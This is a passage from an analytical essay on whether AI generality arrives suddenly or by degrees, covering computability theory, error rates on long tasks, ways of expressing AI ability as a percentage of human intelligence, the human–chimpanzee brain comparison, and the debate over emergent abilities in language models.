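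"Natural" is a vague word, though. *Complexity fits the fittest* (2012) suggests that an idea is natural if it turns up in several fields, but concedes that the scientific community decides for itself what is natural.

A similar pattern exists among problems that computers can solve. P, also called PTIME, is the class of problems a computer can solve within a time limit that is a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check within such a limit. Some problems in NP are "complete", which means that every other problem in NP can be quickly reduced to them. Complete problems are universal for NP in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

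In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that if P and NP are different, NP contains problems that are neither in P nor NP-complete. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, and if they are the same, no such problems exist. Ladner's own example is artificial. One can make such a problem by taking an NP-complete problem and blanking out enormous ranges of input lengths. What remains is hard often enough to stay out of P but too rarely to be complete.

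In 1978 Thomas Schaefer proved that an entire family of problems has no middle: every problem in it is either in P or complete for NP. Each problem is to decide whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, drawn from a fixed set of permitted kinds. Suppose someone is drawing up a guest list. If every condition links two people, in the form "Anna or Ben must come" or "Anna must come or Ben must stay away", a computer can quickly find a list that satisfies them all or show that there is none. With three people in each condition, the problem is complete for NP. Outside such families there are some natural candidates for the middle. The best known is deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels.

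So intermediate cases exist, but most of those known for certain were built on purpose, as Friedberg and Muchnik's were. The problems mathematicians run into in other work generally don't fall between the solvable problems and the halting problem, and we should expect the same of new ones. This is the best support the theory of computation gives the universality view.

Post's question is about problems that no machine can solve, whereas an AI that does useful work solves problems, so a missing middle in the first group doesn't show that there is one in the second. Solvable problems have many natural levels that nobody had to invent to fill a gap, including most of the rows in the table above and the linear bounded automaton.

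Stephen Wolfram generalizes the pattern in his Principle of Computational Equivalence. In *A New Kind of Science*, he writes that there is "essentially just one highest level of computational sophistication", and that almost every process that is not obviously simple reaches it. The principle is a conjecture about nature, not a theorem. *Intermediate degrees*, a note to the same book, discusses the Friedberg–Muchnik construction as a possible exception. It points out that the result concerns only the system's output, and that parts of the machinery inside are certainly universal. That is true, but a system can have universal parts without letting its user run any program they like. For example, a laptop locked to a chess program is universal inside, but its owner cannot use it to write a letter.

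Even if Wolfram is right, the principle does not help the universality view much. Its threshold is "rather low", so it puts a brain, a laptop and Rule 110 on the same level and can't explain what distinguishes a person from Rule 110. Wolfram does not apply the principle directly to minds. In his 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he calls what brains and neural networks do "distinctly weaker" than general computation. Both have a fixed number of neurons and can feed their output back to themselves only to a limited extent. An adult can hold perhaps five or seven items in working memory, which is one reason people generally can't run computer code in their heads. He thinks larger networks have passed a series of thresholds and that brains larger than ours might pass more.

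### Memory, speed and mistakes

A universal machine in a theorem has unlimited memory and time and never makes a mistake. Real machines fall short on all three, and each shortfall is a matter of degree.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that a transformer of fixed size with a context window of a given length can solve the same problems as a Turing machine with a tape of about that length. An older theorem shows that a machine with substantially more tape can always solve some new problems. So a substantially longer window lets the model solve more problems, and there is no length at which it becomes fully general. Giving a model files to write in also extends its memory, as paper extends a person's, but then some of its generality depends on the files.

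Speed matters at least as much. For decades, the smallest known universal machines seemed to be exponentially slow at imitating other machines. If every extra step doubles the time, a job of 100 steps takes about 10³⁰ steps, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Neary and Woods showed that the same machines are much faster when the work is encoded better. The 15-state machine now needs at most around t⁶ steps for a job of t steps, ignoring a constant factor. At a billion steps a second, a job of 1,000 steps could still take it about 30 years, so calling it fully general is correct but not very useful.

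Mistakes have the most striking effect, because they make long tasks much less likely to succeed. The proof for Gemini required the model to apply every rule correctly every time, so Schuurmans and colleagues removed all randomness from its output. In ordinary use, a model sometimes gets a step wrong. If each step has probability p of error, errors are independent and any error ruins the result, a task of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 0.1%, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a task of 10,000 steps succeeds about 0.005% of the time.

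| Error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Length at which half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically never | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 steps |

The last column rises in proportion as the error rate falls, so ability measured by task length grows smoothly. But on the 1,000-step task alone, success jumps from almost never to more than a third of the time, and then to nine times in ten. All three machines could be universal in the theorist's sense, but only one could do a 1,000-step job reliably enough for anyone to pay for it.

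The assumption that any error ruins the whole task is too strict, because people and machines can check their work. Suppose three copies of a model do each step and the majority answer is used. If each copy gets 0.1% of steps wrong, at least two will be wrong on only about three steps in a million, and a task of 10,000 steps will succeed about 97% of the time. These figures hold only if the copies err independently, and copies of one model often make the same mistakes.

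Error correction does give the universality view a threshold that matters in practice. If each copy is right more than half the time, voting of this kind can make each step as reliable as needed by adding copies, which allows tasks of any length. Below that threshold, voting makes the results worse. Von Neumann proved a similar result in the 1950s for machines built from unreliable parts, and Deutsch also treats error correction as essential to universality. But a machine just above the threshold needs a great many copies for every step, and the number falls gradually as the machine improves. The ability to finish long tasks in principle may therefore appear suddenly, well before the number of copies required becomes practical.

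### Explaining as more than computing

Deutsch can accept nearly all of this, because he thinks explaining takes more than computing. Rule 110 is computationally universal but does not explain anything, so the early arrival of universal computers does not count against his view.

This defence loses the support of the theorems about universal machines, because they do not carry over to universal explainers. Computational universality is defined precisely enough for proofs. To show that a model has it, Lewandowski and colleagues had to check 1,857 rules, and anyone with the prompt can check them again. Nobody can write the corresponding list for explaining, because nobody has defined "explanation" exactly enough to say what a machine would have to get right. Only a loose analogy carries over, since a universal computer runs whatever program somebody gives it, while an explainer has to come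 up with the explanation itself.

Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which Hall cited, is the closest thing to an exact definition of a universal learner. Any real machine can only approximate it, with varying success, so the definition does not support the idea of a sharp jump. People are also only partly general by this standard.

Someone could still define the ability to explain as all or nothing, and then prove that it has no intermediate cases. But Post had exact definitions, and intermediate cases turned out to exist even though every natural example had suggested otherwise.

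## Whether a percentage of human intelligence can be measured

Knuth called the machines of 2023 "0.01% intelligent", and his opponents answer that there is no such thing as a fraction of a general mind. Both sides assume that such a percentage would be meaningful.

### What a percentage needs

A percentage comes from dividing one amount by another. This works for length because zero centimetres means no length and all centimetres are equally long. Scales with these two properties are called ratio scales. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper about scoring search engines, gives length and temperature in kelvins as examples. The Celsius scale has equal units but puts its zero at the freezing point of water, so 20°C (about 293 kelvins) is not twice as hot as 10°C (about 283 kelvins). Places in a race do not even have equal units, since the winner may finish a second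 or an hour ahead of the runner-up.

IQ is a poor basis for a percentage. Testers fit people's results to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of zero would therefore mean a result 6.7 standard deviations below average, not an absence of intelligence. Similarly, a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70.

Perrier (2025) complains in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that people who test AI rarely consider which arithmetic their numbers allow. José Hernández-Orallo, who has worked on this problem since the 1990s, tries to build a ratio scale in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), using a test that asks a model to continue a sequence. The difficulty of a question, in bits, is roughly the length of the shortest description of the rule, given the part of the sequence already shown, plus the logarithm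 of the number of steps needed to apply the rule. A language model is used to calculate the length of a description, so a rule that most people would recognise takes few bits to describe. The test excludes ambiguous sequences. After a, b, b, c, c, for example, the next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, but d if every letter after a appears twice.

This scale starts at zero and has equal units, but a percentage of human ability on it still depends on whether ability is measured in bits or by the amount of searching. Each extra bit doubles the work of searching for the rule. If a person can manage questions of 40 bits and a machine can manage 26.7, the machine has 67% of the person's ability measured in bits, but 0.01% measured by the amount of searching.

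### Five ways to get a number

The oldest method compares a machine's computing power with a brain's, as Moravec and Kurzweil did. Operations per second can be meaningfully expressed as a percentage, but estimates of how many it would take to match a brain commonly range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. A machine that performs 10¹³ could therefore have anywhere from 0.01% to 100% of a brain's power. This measure also ignores software, so the percentage is the same whatever program the machine runs.

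Counting correct answers on a test measures what the machine can do, but the result depends on which questions are asked. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. A person answers all the easy ones and 40 of the hard ones, while a machine answers all the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. The machine's score is two-thirds of the person's. If the examiner replaces the easy questions with more hard ones, the machine's score falls to a quarter of the person's, although neither has changed in ability.

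Test scores also don't show how a machine got its answers. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, probably because it had seen the earlier ones. Tests such as the bar exam are designed for people, who have not memorised a large part of the internet. When Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small, several models did dramatically worse.

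A third method counts the share of a job's tasks that a machine can do. Suppose a 40-hour week consists of nine tasks that take an hour each and one that takes 31 hours. A machine that can do the nine short tasks covers 90% of the tasks but only 22.5% of the hours. Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value, which is sensible, but people pay less for a task once a machine does it cheaply. He had to fix the weights at their 2020 values so that automating a task would not reduce its weight in the score.

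METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on difficult and largely software tasks with checkable answers. Hours have a true zero and equal units, so a time horizon can be expressed as a percentage of some length of human work, but the percentage depends on the length chosen.

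| Compared with | Hours | A 27-hour horizon as a share |
|---|---|---|
| A working day | 8 | about 340% |
| A working week | 40 | about 68% |
| A working year | 2,000 | about 1.4% |
| A forty-year career | 80,000 | about 0.03% |

None of these rows is the correct one. People have no agreed horizon, since someone who can work on one problem for a whole career may still be unable to assemble a wardrobe. The figure also doesn't show how reliable the machine is. If mistakes came at a constant rate, a machine that finished half of its 27-hour tasks would finish about 90% of four-hour tasks, but 99% only of tasks that take about 23 minutes.

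The strictest method measures how much paid work an AI can do to a standard a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI built such a test from real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects from 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work. A project counts as completed only if human judges rate the AI's work at least as highly as a paid professional's. When the test came out in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Eight months later Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 16.1%, about twice as many as the next model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

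This method hides near misses, because a machine that did 95% of every project perfectly could still score zero, then jump to a high score after a small improvement. The projects average about 25 hours, close to METR's 27-hour figure, yet Fable 5 completed far fewer than half of them. The two results come from models some months apart, but the kind of work must also matter, because the freelance projects include architecture, animation and 3D design. Even a perfect score would not mean AI could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike much professional work.

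### DeepMind's levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading machines by level instead of percentage. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists the six levels as no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. An emerging AGI is about as good as, or somewhat better than, an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that competent, expert and virtuoso systems must perform at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults on most tasks, and a superhuman system must outperform everyone. Morris and her colleagues rated ChatGPT as emerging.

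Percentiles are ranks, so these levels put machines in order but don't measure the distance between them. The step from the 90th percentile to the 99th might take a week of extra training or ten years. Morris and her colleagues also did not specify which tasks to use, or how many a machine must master to count as general.

Their scheme has several levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general, so it includes something like the universality view's threshold, though they do not argue for it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent masters. DeepMind returned to the subject in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities and says that existing tests do not cover all of them or reliably compare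 machines with people.

### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt at a percentage. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of the required abilities is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research into which human abilities correlate. It divides intelligence into ten areas worth 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI.

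Each area has smaller parts. The ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, are divided into two for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding what other people know or believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. One test of adaptation is a card-sorting game in which the player is told only whether each move was right and has to work out the rule. GPT-5 got no point for adaptation but seven of the ten for reasoning as a whole.

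| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The method has an advantage over most tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists fixed the ten areas in advance, so nobody can declare success by choosing areas where a machine excels.

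Adding the areas together is harder to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent, whatever its total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a machine with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for every area. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its performance. That comparison fits a score based on the lowest result better than it fits a sum, and GPT-5's lowest result was zero.

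*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the ordinary average because strength in one area can make up for failure in another, and proposes a measure that accounts for how balanced the abilities are. The simplest alternative, multiplying the ten results and taking the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a score of 0% instead of 57%.

The choice of areas matters as much as the formula. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure minds rather than bodies. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a score that gives half its weight to sensing and movement, so a machine that scored zero on those could get no more than 50%, even with perfect results in everything else.

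The percentages for a single model vary widely. In late 2025, GPT-5 scored 100% in mathematics, 0% in storing memories and 57% overall on the Hendrycks scale. On the freelance projects it scored 1.7%, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. All these results could be accurate, and there is no more reason to call one of them GPT-5's percentage of human intelligence than any other.

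However, no weighting of the ten areas in the table can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every area. The size of GPT-5's lead does depend on the weights. The two models are equal if only the retrieval of memories counts, while GPT-5 is infinitely better if only reasoning counts.

### The case against a single scale

Some critics think that choosing weights carefully will not help, because there is no single quantity to measure. The technology writer Kevin Kelly compares a scale of intelligence to the old ladder of nature, with lower animals on the rungs beneath us. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is bad at most of what people value. Kelly thinks machines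 will have equally odd combinations of abilities. He also denies that people have general-purpose minds, so he would reject the universality view as well as Knuth's percentage.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that some abilities work against each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but this makes them poor at long-term planning. In a talk summarized in the Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission Versus Truth*, she divides human life into a childhood suited to exploring, an adulthood suited to using what was learned, and an old age suited to caring for others and passing on culture. If improving one ability means giving up some of another, a mind cannot have the maximum of every ability, and it is unclear what 100% of human intelligence would be.

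Steven Pinker, another psychologist, made the most thorough case in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published both sides in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team that wants to win is stupid for one that wants to lose, so he concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.

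Aaronson said he could not define superintelligence but thought he could describe an example. A program that thought exactly as Einstein did, but a thousand times faster, would qualify, especially if it were accompanied by similar copies of other great minds. He added that one could consistently believe AI had come "0% or perhaps 0.00001%" of the way there. The second figure is a thousandth of Knuth's, though Aaronson was measuring progress toward superintelligence rather than toward a human mind.

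Pinker replied that a thousandfold increase in speed hardly matters when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. That increase is only about ten bits in Hernández-Orallo's units. But Aaronson had already assumed that the machine had Einstein's talent for finding the right theory among the countless wrong ones. The extra speed would let it use that talent a thousand times as often, at least until it had to wait for an experiment.

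### Why a rough scale may be enough

Pinker accepts that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor g. The writer Sarah Constantin asked why it could not extend beyond the human range. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker answers that g describes differences among people and does not explain how minds work. He points out that a car with a powerful engine often has a good sound system too, but nobody can use this fact to design a supervehicle. He also notes that simple programs have far outperformed people on parts of IQ tests since the 1970s.

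This is a good argument against using g as a blueprint. Forecasting doesn't require a blueprint, because a correlation can predict how well a machine will do without explaining why. Hernández-Orallo gave his sequence test to twelve language models and found a correlation of 0.76 between their results and Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, at least among the kinds that companies now build.

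The correlation may not hold for a machine built differently, such as the one Byrnes expects. The correlation also does not justify describing a machine's ability as a percentage of human ability, since machines can be very similar to one another while having little in common with people. Mitchell says that success at one task predicts success at similar tasks much better in people than in AI.

Another answer to the critics is to count how many goals a machine can achieve, in how many environments, without claiming to measure one underlying power. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* accepts that generality in this sense has degrees, but denies that there is any non-arbitrary way to combine the goals and environments into one figure, because for every formula there will be an equally plausible one that gives a very different result. This is true, but economists face the same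 difficulty when they calculate inflation. They choose a basket of goods, keep it fixed for a while and say what is in it, and the figure is useful even though another basket would give a different one.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) avoids even this choice. It uses a language model to rate how much each test question demands of several separate abilities, then uses the ratings to predict whether an AI will succeed on other questions. Such a profile is less convenient than a single number but more useful to someone who wants to know which jobs will change.

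### Have machines already arrived?

Some people think machines already have general intelligence, if generality means competence across many kinds of task. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares the language models of its time to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the best-known recent version of the case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. They require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and good performance within each. They do not require perfection, a body or a humanlike way of thinking, because we would still consider a person intelligent if they lacked one of these.

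Chen and colleagues group their evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual people. The next tier includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and that the third is a higher standard than we apply to most people.

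In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a gigantic table listing a reply to every possible input would pass any such test without being intelligent. This shows that behaviour does not prove intelligence, but it matters less for Knuth's question, because a table that did everyone's work would change the world as much as a mind would. Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that Chen and colleagues start from a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks people can, then dismiss the demand for physical tasks as anthropocentric. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds a similar slip from general intelligence to the term AGI. It treats intelligence as many interrelated abilities, so the answer to the question in Chen and colleagues' title is yes in one sense and no in another.

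Chen and colleagues make a persuasive case that current systems are broad. It would be strange to call a system narrow when it can translate Latin, write software and solve olympiad problems. But a system can be general in this sense and still fail at more than 80% of freelance projects. If current machines are general, they became so well before being able to do most people's work, and the percentages measure what has been improving since.

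### What is left of 0.01%

Knuth's remark still holds as a claim about order. The claim that weaker machines will come before superintelligence requires only a way to tell which of two machines is weaker. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 shows that this is sometimes possible whatever weights one prefers.

A percentage also makes sense as a claim about a stated collection of tasks. "AI can do 2.5% of these 240 projects to a professional standard" was a clear statement in 2025, and it stays true even if general intelligence is all or nothing. People who hold the universality view can deny that such a machine has 2.5% of a mind, but they must still accept that clients would take the work.

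Knuth's figure of 0.01% does not hold up as a measurement of intelligence itself. The Hendrycks scale uses whole points, so 0.01% is not a possible score. GPT-4, which was stronger than the model Knuth questioned but came from the same spring, scores 27% on that scale, 2,700 times his figure.

A small percentage also gives little indication of how long the intermediate phase will last. Getting from 0.01% to 100% takes just over 13 doublings, which is about 13 years at one doubling a year and less than four and a half years at one every four months. If machines instead improved by equal amounts each year, and had taken the 73 years from Turing's 1950 paper to Knuth's letter to reach 0.01%, they would need about another 730,000 years to reach 100%.

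## Whether more of the same produces sudden new abilities: brains and AI models

Both of those calculations assume that machines improve smoothly. Human intelligence, the only known case of general intelligence, may not have developed that way. Chimpanzees and people have much the same kind of brain, but only people have been to the moon. If a somewhat larger brain made that difference, a somewhat larger AI model might also gain major new abilities that earlier models showed little sign of.

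### The larger brain

Hall compared the numbers of humans and chimpanzees, whose lines separated about 5 million years ago and still have almost the same genes. There are perhaps 100,000 chimpanzees, and about that many humans are born every eight hours. Hall thought a difference this large needs a qualitative explanation, such as an unlimited ability to learn.

On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and that humans have no extra module for engineering. Human brains are wired somewhat differently and have a more developed prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, but the main difference is that they are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet the gap in abilities opened quickly by evolutionary standards.

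Counting neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, gives a smaller ratio, about two to one between people and chimpanzees. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the human average at 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cortex. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives estimates of about 8 billion cortical neurons for chimpanzees, 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 5.6 billion for the African elephant. The prefrontal cortex differs more, since it makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*.

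A factor of two is not much, because people differ from one another by as much. Three studies of the human cortex found ranges of 7 to 14, 10 to 25 and 15 to 32 billion neurons, yet people at the bottom of these ranges are not considered halfway to chimpanzees in ability. Neanderthals are also hard to explain by size, since Hall notes that their brains were about 10% larger than ours but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He concludes that they had more specialised minds, which suggests that they lacked something other than neurons. Hall and Yudkowsky both believe in a threshold, but only Yudkowsky's version suggests that more of the same would be enough to cross it.

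### What evolution was selecting for

In the best-known reply, *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so their skill at these could improve quickly once circumstances changed and it became an advantage. He adds that passing on knowledge greatly helps the group but barely helps the individual, and evolution acts mainly on individuals. He concludes that progress is smooth in whatever a process selects for and may be abrupt in everything else. AI developers select for usefulness, so he expects AI's usefulness to rise smoothly.

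Yudkowsky partly agrees, saying in Yudkowsky and Christiano that the curve should look somewhat different when designers are aiming at generality. But evolution made humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to an animal much like a chimpanzee, and humans could master many new fields at once. He infers that small changes with such broad effects exist, whether or not anyone is looking for them. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have but less than 10% of the impact.

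Christiano's view allows for such changes if developers find them early, while they are still worth little. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that developers would. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he put the chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to AI at 30%. Researchers had neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Developers also often train a model on what is easy to measure and hope that other skills follow, so an important ability may emerge by accident, much as it did in evolution.

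Ngo also mentions a difference that favours Christiano's view. A wild animal has to do everything for itself, so an ape with large gaps in its abilities could not survive. An AI with such gaps can be useful years before they close, because people can do whatever it cannot.

### Culture as the cause

People may owe their success less to individual cleverness than to knowledge that builds up over generations, which researchers call cumulative culture. Nobody could design a rocket from scratch, for example. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes the "ratchet effect" of cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what earlier ones worked out.

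Cumulative culture may have a threshold of its own. Ngo cites experiments suggesting that such culture depends heavily on accurate copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly 95% of the time instead of 90%, the skill survives on average for twice as many generations. The number of learners matters too. Suppose two young apes watch each adult that can make a certain tool. If each young ape has a 45% chance of learning the skill, an adult passes it on to 0.9 others on average, and it eventually dies out. At 55% the average is 1.1, and the skill can spread. This average is the reproduction factor again, so the human case may support the feedback view better than the universality view.

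Experiments with people fit this account. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews studies in which chains of participants made things such as paper aeroplanes and baskets and handed them on. The products were more likely to improve along the chain when participants could teach or talk, or when the groups were larger.

Other animals have culture too, but less of it. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began washing the sand off sweet potatoes in a stream, and within a decade the habit had grown to include washing them in the sea between bites. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* tells this story and reports an ability in bees that many people had thought only humans had. So the ingredients of culture developed gradually, even if their effect was sudden.

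It is unclear what the AI equivalent would be. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that language and science may not be thresholds for machines, because AI models had some knowledge of both from the beginning. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against assuming that whatever makes a species unusual today also caused its rise. For example, chihuahuas are harmless compared with wolves, but their ancestors did not become chihuahuas because they were unusually harmless.

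A single case, such as the human brain, can prove that more of the same can produce sudden new abilities, but not how often this happens. The human case is an especially poor guide to frequency because only a species that had been through the change would be here to discuss it. AI models have also grown fourfold several times already. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is about a thousandfold increase, equivalent to five fourfold increases in a row. A parameter is not a neuron, so the increase that matters may not have been among these five, but each gave researchers a chance to see what more of the same produces.

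### Sudden learning in a single model

By 2026 researchers had good evidence that a language model can acquire a particular ability abruptly, and that chance helps determine when. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of public models with saved copies from throughout their training. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed in their random starting values.

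In one of their tests, the model had to continue a repeated list. If a list of numbers runs up to 9, then starts again and reaches 8, the model should answer 9. At each of the two largest sizes, the model learned to do this in all ten runs, but some of the smaller models never did. In the run they plotted, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came at quite different times in different runs, and larger models made it earlier on average.

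Baherwani and colleagues traced the leap to the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier pieces of text feed into the next prediction. Before the leap, the relevant heads drew on the whole text almost evenly. Afterwards, one drew on the previous item and another on the item to be copied. To test whether this change caused the leap, they imposed the patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the later copy of the model on the earlier one, and most of the ability appeared at once.

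A second experiment suggests why there was so little progress beforehand. The model is given 16 random binary digits and must produce 16 more. Each new digit depends on whether the sum of three particular earlier digits is odd or even. There are 560 ways to choose three digits from 16, and a model that has found only one or two of the right three is still right only half the time, so nothing guides training towards the full answer. The model's errors stayed level for long stretches and fell sharply whenever it found another set of three. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the heads towards the right digits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

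These models are very small, and copying a list is much simpler than running a company. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuities in small systems and compares them with the abrupt gains of large ones. Whether large models gain abilities abruptly had been in dispute since 2022.

### The report of emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As models grow, their performance stays near the level of guessing, then rises well above it. They argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models.

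They collected dozens of examples. The table gives the scale at which some of the abilities first appeared or a technique first helped. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
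| Mathematical word problems, with written steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 3 × 10²⁴ |

On the test in the last row, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers thought the design might be at fault and suggested building a model of similar size that read text in both directions. Google's PaLM then passed the test with the old design and more computation. The missing ability had required more scale, not a new design, and the same could be true of whatever today's models lack.

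The table also shows how much the threshold depends on the method. A LaMDA model trained to write out its working began to benefit from doing so on eight-digit sums at 40 million parameters. GPT-3, without such training, needed over 4,000 times as many parameters for five-digit sums. Wei and colleagues themselves said that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data can lower it.

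The graphs also had few points. PaLM's jump was between a model with 62 billion parameters and one with 540 billion, and its ability could have grown gradually between those sizes. Wei and colleagues also warned that tests that accept only an exactly correct answer can hide steady improvement, which became the centre of the dispute. On six of the tasks, they found that the probability small models gave to the correct answers rose with model size, while their scores stayed near the level of guessing.

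### The mirage

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp jumps come mostly from how answers are scored. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets steadily better at individual digits can seem to learn sums with five-digit answers suddenly. Suppose its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%. The average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, while the share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%.

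Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted the wrong digits, scores improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. They also made the tests longer, because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. On the longer tests, even the smallest models did better than chance.

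Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the option the model rates most likely is the right one. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so the figure doesn't simply reflect a lack of other rules. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

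In a further test, they produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure. This is strong evidence that scoring can create the appearance of a jump, but it does not show that all apparent jumps come from scoring.

One of their measures also misses some jumps. It divides a model family's total rise in score by the median rise in score from one model size to the next. If scores go 5%, 6%, 7% and 90%, the result is 85. If they go 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, it is only 8.5, although most people would call the last step sudden in both cases.

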